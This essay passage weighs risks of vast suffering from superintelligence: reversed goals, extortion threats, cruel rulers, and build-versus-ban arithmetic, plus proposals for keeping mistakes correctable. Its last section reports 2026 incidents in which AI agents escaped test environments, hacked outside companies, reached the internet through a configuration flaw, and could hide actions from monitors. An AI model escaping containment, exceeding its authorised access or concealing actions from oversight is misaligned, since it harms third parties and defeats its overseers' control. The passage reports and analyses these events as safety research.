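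The researchers in these later experiments chose harmful data on purpose, and giving bad answers is very far from causing suffering across a galaxy. The results don't give a probability for Tomasik's scenario, but they do weaken the reassurance that backups and a majority vote would prevent a reversal. Those safeguards would catch a bit flipped by accident, but every backup would preserve a reversal the system had learned.

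Tomasik supposes that, by default, the future will contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI system that cares about suffering could remove at most that millionth, whereas one whose concern was reversed would create the maximum. If the chance of a reversal were above one in a million, trying to give the system this concern would do more harm than good on average. He calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion on the question. He suggests safeguards such as having separate teams describe the goals independently. If three teams each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the error, the chance that all three made it would be one in a billion, provided that they didn't share the misunderstanding that caused it.

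In *Hyperexistential separation*, Yudkowsky proposes keeping AI designs far from any design whose outcome would be worse than everyone's quick death. On this principle, a system that contains an exact description of human values is dangerous because it differs so little from one that pursues the opposite. Protective lock-in has the same problem, since a system that can recognise severe suffering in any kind of mind also has much of the knowledge it would need to cause it. Using that knowledge only as a check that rejects harmful plans may be safer than giving the system a goal to pursue. If the check stopped working, the system would be no worse than an unprotected one, but if the check worked in reverse, the system would approve only the harmful plans.

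No single set of values is safest against every near miss. Tomasik points out that someone who cared only about happiness could give an AI system their values without risking vast torment if the sign were reversed, because minimising happiness doesn't require creating pain. But they would run a large risk of the system filling the universe with badly designed minds. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would avoid creating those minds, but if the sign were reversed, their system would maximise suffering.

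Near misses also don't show that indifferent AI is safer overall. The risk of a near miss would be close to zero with no alignment research, and zero if the research succeeded perfectly. It is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower it. Tomasik stresses that near misses are only one source of suffering. An indifferent system would simulate animals being eaten alive if that were useful, while a near miss might capture enough of human values to avoid the worst kinds of agony. Gloor expects most failed attempts at alignment to cause about as much suffering as a system with arbitrary goals, and a small number to cause far more. He thinks alignment research is about neutral or slightly helpful for reducing suffering if researchers give little attention to the worst failures, and very helpful if they give them a lot.

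### Threats against people who care

People can put pressure on someone who cares about suffering by threatening to cause it. In an example from *Better Futures*, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat a great many unless he hands over resources. The threat would be useless if Bob didn't care. An AI system built to prevent suffering could be threatened in the same way, whereas nobody would have a reason to torture anyone to influence an AI that was indifferent to suffering.

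Even if people rarely carried out such threats, the harm could be large compared with everything good in the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which 1% of all resources go into carrying out the worst possible threats. If the other 99% produce as much good as possible and suffering counts as much as happiness, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of the maximum. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1, which is slightly below zero.

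A threat works only if carrying it out harms the person making it much less than it harms the victim. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* measures this as the ratio of the victim's loss to the threatener's. In one example, Alice can press a button that costs her $500 and does 20 times as much harm to Bob. If the button destroyed all of both people's money, the ratio would be one, and Bob would have little reason to believe she would press it. Threats to simulate suffering could have a very high ratio, because Alice would lose only some computing time while Bob might regard the result as the worst thing that had ever happened.

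*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2018) suggests a defence against threats. Before anyone threatens him, Bob changes his own values so that he also dreads something harmless, such as someone making a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres across. Alice, who wants to extort him, then threatens to make the sphere, and nobody suffers if she carries out the threat. But Bob may still give in, so Alice could still extort his resources and use them to become more powerful. The defence also depends on Bob dreading the sphere as much as he dreads suffering, and nobody knows how to give an advanced AI system such precise preferences.

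Laws might prevent some threats. Most countries already forbid blackmail and extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people with very different values would all agree on a legal system that reliably stopped the most destructive threats. There is little public research on such threats, partly because researchers worry that sharing their findings could make threats more common.

Gloor notes that extortion of this kind requires at least two powerful agents with different goals, such as an AI system with humane values and either a rival without them or an alien civilisation it meets much later. A singleton, meaning one power that controls everything, would therefore face no such threat on Earth, but much would depend on who held that power.

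### Who takes total power?

MacAskill warns in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the people most likely to seize total power may be unusually cruel. Such a ruler might torture his enemies for entertainment. People who want total power for its own sake also have less reason to hesitate than people who worry about making mistakes, which could help them take it first.

Even a rare trait could be common among dictators. Suppose one person in a hundred is dangerously cruel, and such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to seize total power. Then about 9% of dictators would be dangerously cruel. If cruel people were 50 times as likely to seize power, about a third of dictators would be. MacAskill doesn't estimate how much more likely cruel people are to seize power, and the sources he lists on dictators' psychology are popular articles. Twentieth-century history makes it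 plausible that they are more likely to do so, but nobody can derive a probability from that claim.

A cruel dictator also wouldn't necessarily cause an s-risk. Torturing a million enemies would be a terrible crime, but the suffering would be small compared with all the suffering in Earth's history. To cause suffering on an astronomical scale, he would have to create enormous numbers of new victims, or run a civilisation in which other people did so. A dictator who was indifferent to suffering and let a vast economy depend on miserable minds might do more harm than a sadist with a limited number of enemies.

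However, a dictator might give up power or reflect on his values. The concern also applies mainly to people who take power by force or deceit. If many countries negotiated a protective rule and no one person controlled its enforcement, any one leader's personality would matter much less. But such an agreement would take time, and a coup might need only a few people.

### Suffering among the enforcers

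A protective authority would need overseers to enforce its rules, and it might make them suffer, as might any other institution that keeps its AI officials loyal by testing and resetting them. Gloor mentions that suffering may be related to powerful ways of learning, and that an AI system indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of sentient assistants, including robot overseers.

Even if inspectors were a small proportion of all minds, there could be a huge number of them. Bostrom estimates that one star could support 10²⁵ simulated human minds. If the authority used one inspector for every thousand minds, it would need 10²² inspectors, over a trillion times the number of people alive today. If those inspectors suffered severely, the result would be an s-risk even if all the minds they watched over were happy.

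The authority could try to avoid this by applying its rule to its own staff. It might use systems that don't learn in the ways most likely to involve suffering, even if they were slower. Gloor expects an AI system with compassionate goals to make this kind of sacrifice, for example by running fewer simulations and using slightly less efficient designs. But the authority can protect its staff only if it knows what makes a mind suffer, and if the founders were wrong about that, the inspectors would be among the victims. A tyrant would need loyal enforcers too, so a cruel regime would face much the same problem as a protective one. The problem counts mainly against choosing either regime over a society that could manage without permanent enforcement.

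### Protection compared with what?

If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, protections against all the suffering it might cause are extremely valuable. But they are a reason to build it only to the extent that they would also prevent suffering that would have happened without it. Similarly, an airbag is a good reason to choose one car over another but a poor reason to drive instead of staying at home, because the accident it protects against happens only on the road.

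To see what this means for the decision, suppose people can either build superintelligence now, with the best protections they have, or ban it. Four chances matter to someone who wants only to avoid vast suffering:

- a is the chance that building now leads to vast suffering despite the protections.
- L is the chance that a ban lapses and someone builds superintelligence later.
- a′ is the chance that this later project leads to vast suffering.
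- c is the chance of comparable suffering from other causes that a superintelligence built now would have stopped.

If people build now, they face the chance a. If they ban it, they face L × a′ from a later project, plus c from everything else the superintelligence would have prevented. (Suffering that would happen whatever they chose adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels.) On suffering alone, building now is therefore better only if

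a < L × a′ + c.

The table uses illustrative values of 2% for a and 60% for L, and shows the result for different values of the other two variables. The value for L is close to the chance that a ban with a 1% yearly risk of lapsing will lapse within a century.

| Risk from a later project (a′) | Other suffering prevented (c) | Chance of vast suffering after a ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
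| 2% | 0 | 1.2% | Ban |
| 5% | 0 | 3% | Build now |
| 2% | 1% | 2.2% | Build now |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1.3% | Ban |

In the first row, the later project is as dangerous as the present one but might never happen, so the ban is better. If c is zero, the ban is better whenever a′ equals a and the ban has any chance of lasting. Someone who wants to build now to prevent suffering therefore has to believe either that a later project would be more dangerous or that there is other suffering to prevent. With L at 60% and c at zero, the later project has to be more than 1.67 times as dangerous as the present one for building now to be better.

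When c is zero, the choice depends only on the ratio of a to a′, not on the size of the risk. A person could decide without knowing whether superintelligence has a one-in-fifty or a one-in-a-million chance of causing vast suffering, as long as they could judge whether a later project would be more or less dangerous. Near misses, threats, cruel rulers, overlooked minds and suffering enforcers are all reasons to think a is higher than it first seems, but most of them would be dangers for a later project too. If each of them doubled both a and a′, the choice would stay the same, so it depends on how these dangers would change during the delay.

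The odds of vast suffering if a ban lapses could be lower or higher than if we build now. Researchers might learn which programs can suffer and how to prevent reversed goals. But the ban might fail because a reckless government broke it in secret, and that government might be more likely to have a cruel leader or to skip safety checks. It's therefore a mistake to treat every lapse alike. Suppose that half of the 60% chance of a lapse comes from secret projects with a 5% risk of vast suffering, and the other half from careful projects, begun with public agreement, with a 0.5% risk. The total risk after a ban is 0.3 × 5% + 0.3 × 0.5%, or 1.65%, and the ban is slightly better than building now. If two-thirds of the lapses were secret projects, the total would be 2.1% and building now would be slightly better.

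The condition also assumes that a superintelligence built now would stop anyone else from building a more dangerous one later. If it could not, the later project could happen in either case, so the risk from that project would not be a reason to build now. Building now would then be better only if c were larger than a. The term L × a′ therefore belongs in the condition only if the first superintelligence has a degree of control over the world that many people would find alarming in itself.

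Finally, the condition treats every case of vast suffering as equally bad. That would be a mistake if c mostly concerned suffering on Earth and an AI disaster would spread suffering across many star systems. If the AI disaster would be ten times as bad, c would count for 0.1% in the third row of the table, the total after a ban would be 1.3%, and the ban would be better.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

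There is more evidence about L than about the other three inputs, but still not much. There are records of how long empires, states and a few technological bans have lasted, but no country has ever tried to enforce a worldwide ban on something as valuable as superintelligence might be.

Even people who have studied the question disagree about a. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than that. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since DiGiovanni's claim covers only the worst cases and Sotala and Gloor's covers every kind of astronomical suffering. The experiments on reversed values show that one kind of failure is possible in today's systems, but not how often it would happen in a superintelligence whose makers had tried hard to prevent it.

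There is no direct evidence for a′, because it depends on a project that doesn't exist yet, under a government nobody can identify. If safety tests became more reliable during a ban and countries let in one another's inspectors, that would suggest a′ is lower than a. Discoveries of secret computing centres would suggest it is higher.

As for c, factory farming shows that people will tolerate enormous suffering without superintelligence. But it has happened on only one planet, and c includes only suffering that is comparable to an AI disaster and that a superintelligence would have stopped. Estimates of c therefore depend on whether a society without superintelligence would spread through space or create vast numbers of digital minds. A society that banned superintelligence but kept AGI could do both, and might also end up with a permanent tyranny. If the ban also covered AGI, c would probably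 be much smaller, though the ban could be harder to enforce and L might rise.

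## Can advanced AI be built without losing the power to correct mistakes?

People could build advanced AI and still put off irreversible steps, such as giving one leader an army of loyal machines or dividing up the stars. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill collects several proposals for doing this. He warns that he has not vetted them deeply, and he expects many of his ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful. If some of the proposals work, there is a third option besides building superintelligence now or banning it, in which things may still go wrong but people can fix more of them.

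### Keeping power divided

MacAskill begins with preventing autocracy after AGI, where the aim is to postpone the moment when a ruler no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. He draws on a study of AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry about AI systems loyal to a leader instead of an institution, secret loyalties that nobody can detect, and small groups with exclusive access to AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design. He suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. Armed forces could buy their AI from several suppliers, and tight information security could limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its models.

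AI companies, armed forces and governments would all have to follow the rules, and their leaders are the people with the most to gain from cheating. A president planning a coup won't enforce rules against one, so the rules have to be in place beforehand, with several branches of government checking compliance. Existing autocracies won't comply at all. MacAskill proposes dealing with them through communication tools that are hard to censor, and through export controls and protection against theft to keep them from catching up in AI.

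He doesn't want a single democracy to dominate either, because it could become autocratic once it no longer needs its citizens as workers or soldiers. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan hold essential parts of the computer chip supply chain. Since chip factories are slow to build, these countries would have bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, though presumably only until the leading country had factories of its own.

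These aims can conflict. One way to stop autocracies from dominating is to speed up AI development in democracies, and MacAskill admits that some of his measures could contribute to an arms race.

### Leaving space unsettled

Rules for space would postpone both the capture of most of the sun's energy by one country or company and the first allocation of other stars. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured most of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting anyone. A temporary lead in technology could then become a permanent lead in wealth.

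Every government and company capable of reaching these resources would have to comply. MacAskill thinks the United States could set precedents for the rest, but its current policy is very permissive towards private extraction. He suggests bans on owning certain kinds or amounts of resources, or a rule that claims need approval from many countries. An agreement could also take effect only later, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Such a delay makes the agreement easy to accept now, because nobody has to give anything up yet. But if the space economy doubled every six months while the Earth's stood still, it would grow from 1% to 100% in a little over three years, leaving little time to settle any details the negotiators had left open.

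One breach might be enough to defeat the agreement. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the first settlers may keep what they take, and the countries that obeyed the law will have lost their share. Anyone who suspects that others will cheat then has a reason to launch first. MacAskill suggests a clause that would permit travel beyond the solar system only if there is international agreement or if inspectors verify that its purpose is scientific. That would be hard to verify. The lighter of Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators weighs 30 grams and would fit easily inside a scientific probe, so inspectors would probably do better to look for the launchers.

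If everyone observed a thousand-year delay, civilisation would lose only a tiny part of what it could ever reach, because cosmic expansion will take about 150 billion years to cut the groups of galaxies off from one another.

### Laws that expire

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should end unless people reauthorise them, perhaps every 20 years. This would avoid permanently settling questions that people don't yet understand, such as what rights to give AI systems, how to use space, and who should govern a project to build AGI. The people who hold power under a temporary arrangement would have to allow a real vote when it expires. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

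The modern precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and replaced the interim ones four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first agreements were temporary. But Intelsat had no army, so its members' willingness to renegotiate is weak evidence of what a government with AI soldiers would do.

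Fast AI also makes calendar dates less useful for scheduling reviews of laws. If AI systems fit a century of research and politics into a few years, a review after 20 years may come far too late. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has performed a certain amount of computation. The review would then come sooner if AI use grew faster, though whoever owned the data centres could influence the date.

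Renewal votes can become a formality if an institution's leaders learn to influence the voters. Suppose an institution must win a vote every 20 years to continue. If it has a 90% chance of winning each vote, it has about a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. If its leaders raise the 90% to 99%, its chance of lasting that long rises to about 61%.

Somebody also has to be able to enforce the expiry date. MacAskill thinks a project in control of superintelligence might grow into something like a world government, because its board would decide what the system obeys, and the system's labour could quickly make up more than 99% of the economy. The project could then choose whether to hand power back. Its leaders might also use their first term to acquire the means for a longer second one, a process MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity. The AI enforcement that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman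 suggest for treaties might help. The systems that guard the project could stop taking the board's orders on the expiry date unless the member countries had renewed its authority. But the members would have to install those systems before the board grew strong enough to refuse.

Expiry dates put good rules at risk as much as bad ones. If a law against tormenting digital minds came up for renewal every 20 years, with a 95% chance of being renewed each time, it would more likely than not lapse within 280 years. Someone who wants to prevent vast suffering might therefore put expiry dates on grants of power but not on bans on cruelty.

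### Slowing the intelligence explosion

A slower intelligence explosion would postpone many irreversible steps, including some nobody has thought of. At least the United States and China would have to slow down, unless one country or coalition were far enough ahead to do so alone. Such a leader could keep humans involved in every stage of AI research. It could also choose not to pool its companies' computers. MacAskill estimates that pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

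Software is the hardest part of AI development to control, because better algorithms alone might make AI much more capable, and inspectors can't count algorithms as they can power stations. MacAskill finds physical limits more promising, such as an international cap on how many chips or power stations each country builds in a year. He also suggests giving AI systems welfare rights and paying them for their work. Payment would slow AI research by making it more expensive, and decent treatment would be good in itself if the systems can suffer. Without international agreement, though, such rules would burden only the countries that followed them.

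Each country has a motive to race while the other goes slowly, which is a prisoner's dilemma. MacAskill is more hopeful because the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose that in each round both countries get 3 if both go slowly and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 5. They agree to go slowly, and if either breaks the agreement, both race from then on. If p is the chance that another round follows, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − p) and breaking it is worth 5 + p/(1 − p). Keeping it is better whenever p is above one half.

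During an intelligence explosion, p could be low, because one secret sprint might produce a lead that the other country can never overcome. MacAskill expects spies to discover any sprint fairly soon. The agreement therefore depends on whether a country can detect cheating before the cheater wins, and nobody knows how long either would take.

MacAskill also imagines China letting the United States lead in exchange for credible promises to share power and wealth. He thinks this would suit the Americans too, since 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. The average share is the same, so a government should prefer the deal if it fears losing everything more than it wants the last fifth. However, having a single leader or project also makes autocracy more likely, so he prefers versions in which several companies, several democracies or the whole world share control.

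### What to do with the time

The long reflection is the best-known idea for using such a delay. In Ord's account in *The Precipice*, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then deliberate, perhaps for a very long time, about what to do with the universe.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how this might gradually lead to stable values. People who are unsure of their values could start by making society stable in other ways, for instance by preventing wars. Over hundreds of years of thought, they might become more confident in their values and so less and less likely to change their minds. Their values could end up extremely stable without anyone locking them in on a particular day. But a small ruling group could go through the same process without anyone else taking part.

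Some things would have to stay fixed from the start, because reflection is pointless if someone settles the galaxy or seizes power in the meantime. The plan is therefore open to Hanson's objection that an authority strong enough to protect the discussion could also impose its own conclusion.

Waiting could also be terrible for existing victims. If people went on killing 70 billion land animals a year for meat during 500 years of reflection, 35 trillion would die. The delay should therefore apply only to steps that nobody can undo. A ban on factory farming doesn't need to wait for a complete theory of ethics, since later generations could repeal it if it proved to be a mistake.

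### Institutions that only some changes can reach

A society could also protect its openness with an institution that can be changed only through endorsed processes, such as votes or moral reflection. For example, its AI officials might throw out forged ballots and refuse to join a coup, but carry out any law that won a fair vote, including one the society's founders would have hated. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that protecting openness this way might use some of the same methods as locking in particular values. The AI officials would still need error correction, testing and protection against value drift, but they would be loyal to a procedure rather than to particular values.

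That procedure would then be the permanent part, and mistakes in it would be hard to correct. For example, the founders would have to decide who votes. If digital minds can vote, a rich candidate could make a billion copies of a loyal supporter and win every election, but if digital minds can't vote, the beings most likely to suffer in vast numbers have no say. The founders could leave the question to later voters, but a majority might then exclude everyone else.

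Any system that allows bad rules to be corrected also allows good rules to be replaced by bad ones. Suppose that in an open society a bad rule has a 10% chance of being corrected each century, and a good rule has a 2% chance of being replaced by a bad one. In the long run, the society will have the bad rule for 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 17%, of the time. Making a rule permanent would do better only if the founders had more than an 83% chance of choosing the good one. People have been badly wrong about which beings can suffer for most of history, so few founders could honestly claim such a high chance of being right on a question like that.

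Openness looks worse in this comparison if demagogues are as effective as reformers. With both chances at 10%, the society has the bad rule half the time, and founders who are even slightly more likely to be right than wrong would do better to make their choice permanent. The calculation also assumes that the society remains open. A vote to abolish voting would end that openness, so an institution meant to stay correctable has good reason to refuse to carry out that one decision.

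### Never, or not yet?

A prohibition on superintelligence can also allow for later change. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition that would stay in force until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

Until both conditions hold, this forbids exactly what a permanent prohibition would, and the two differ only if the evidence becomes favourable. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, waiting to learn was better than never building, except for people who saw little or no value in a good outcome, who therefore have a reason to want a permanent refusal. Most others have a reason to prefer a conditional one.

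A conditional refusal leaves some risk, because scientists can agree and still be wrong. Suppose that 2% of proposed superintelligent systems would be disastrous, and that scientists approve 90% of the safe ones but also 20% of the disastrous ones. About 0.45% of approved systems would then be disastrous. A permanent prohibition would remove this risk for as long as it lasted, but no generation can guarantee that later ones will keep it.

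MacAskill's temporary laws end unless people renew them, whereas the Statement's prohibition continues unless people lift it. If a ban on superintelligence had a 20-year expiry date, a deadlocked parliament could let it lapse by accident. Someone worried about irreversible steps should therefore want restrictions on them to continue by default and permission for them to expire by default.

The two conditions leave out some things that matter to the argument from irreversibility. A superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be controllable, and scientists might call a system safe without asking whether the digital minds it creates would suffer. Public support might prevent the first problem, but probably not the second if most people cared little about digital minds. A third condition could require the builders to show how people would detect and undo a serious mistake. The Statement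 also doesn't specify who would decide when its conditions had been met, and it leaves AGI legal.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference, but that what people learn later could make particular ways of achieving it unwise on balance.

### Stopping and restarting in 2026

OpenAI tried pausing some of its AI work several times in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could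 reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller training runs while it held back its largest, which it restarted on 28 August. The company said that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

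About three weeks after the restart, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet.

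OpenAI says it repaired these flaws. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found others in a separate review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The August repairs had not been enough, but OpenAI could try again because the September failure was small.

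OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Scraps Release Of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back, and said that the responsible approach for now was to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

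OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop when it did. Anthropic launched a new model on the day the cancellation became public. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter about this problem, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that society may need "the option to buy time" but that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask for a pause. Their request suggests that they don't yet have a reliable way to slow the whole industry.

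These events show that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes stop for days or weeks after an obvious failure, but they are weak evidence about whether people could correct a superintelligent civilisation. OpenAI controlled the computers it was using to train its models, and society did not yet depend on those models for food or defence. A superintelligence might foresee an attempt to stop it and resist, and some copies of it might be light-years away.

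Stopping an AI system is also easier than undoing what it has done. The pauses did not reverse the break-in at Hugging Face, and by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The company could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not yet released the model.

OpenAI also knew that something had gone wrong. Its monitoring system checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A civilisation might use miserable digital minds as ordinary workers without doing any of these things, and then a system like OpenAI's would give nobody a reason to stop.
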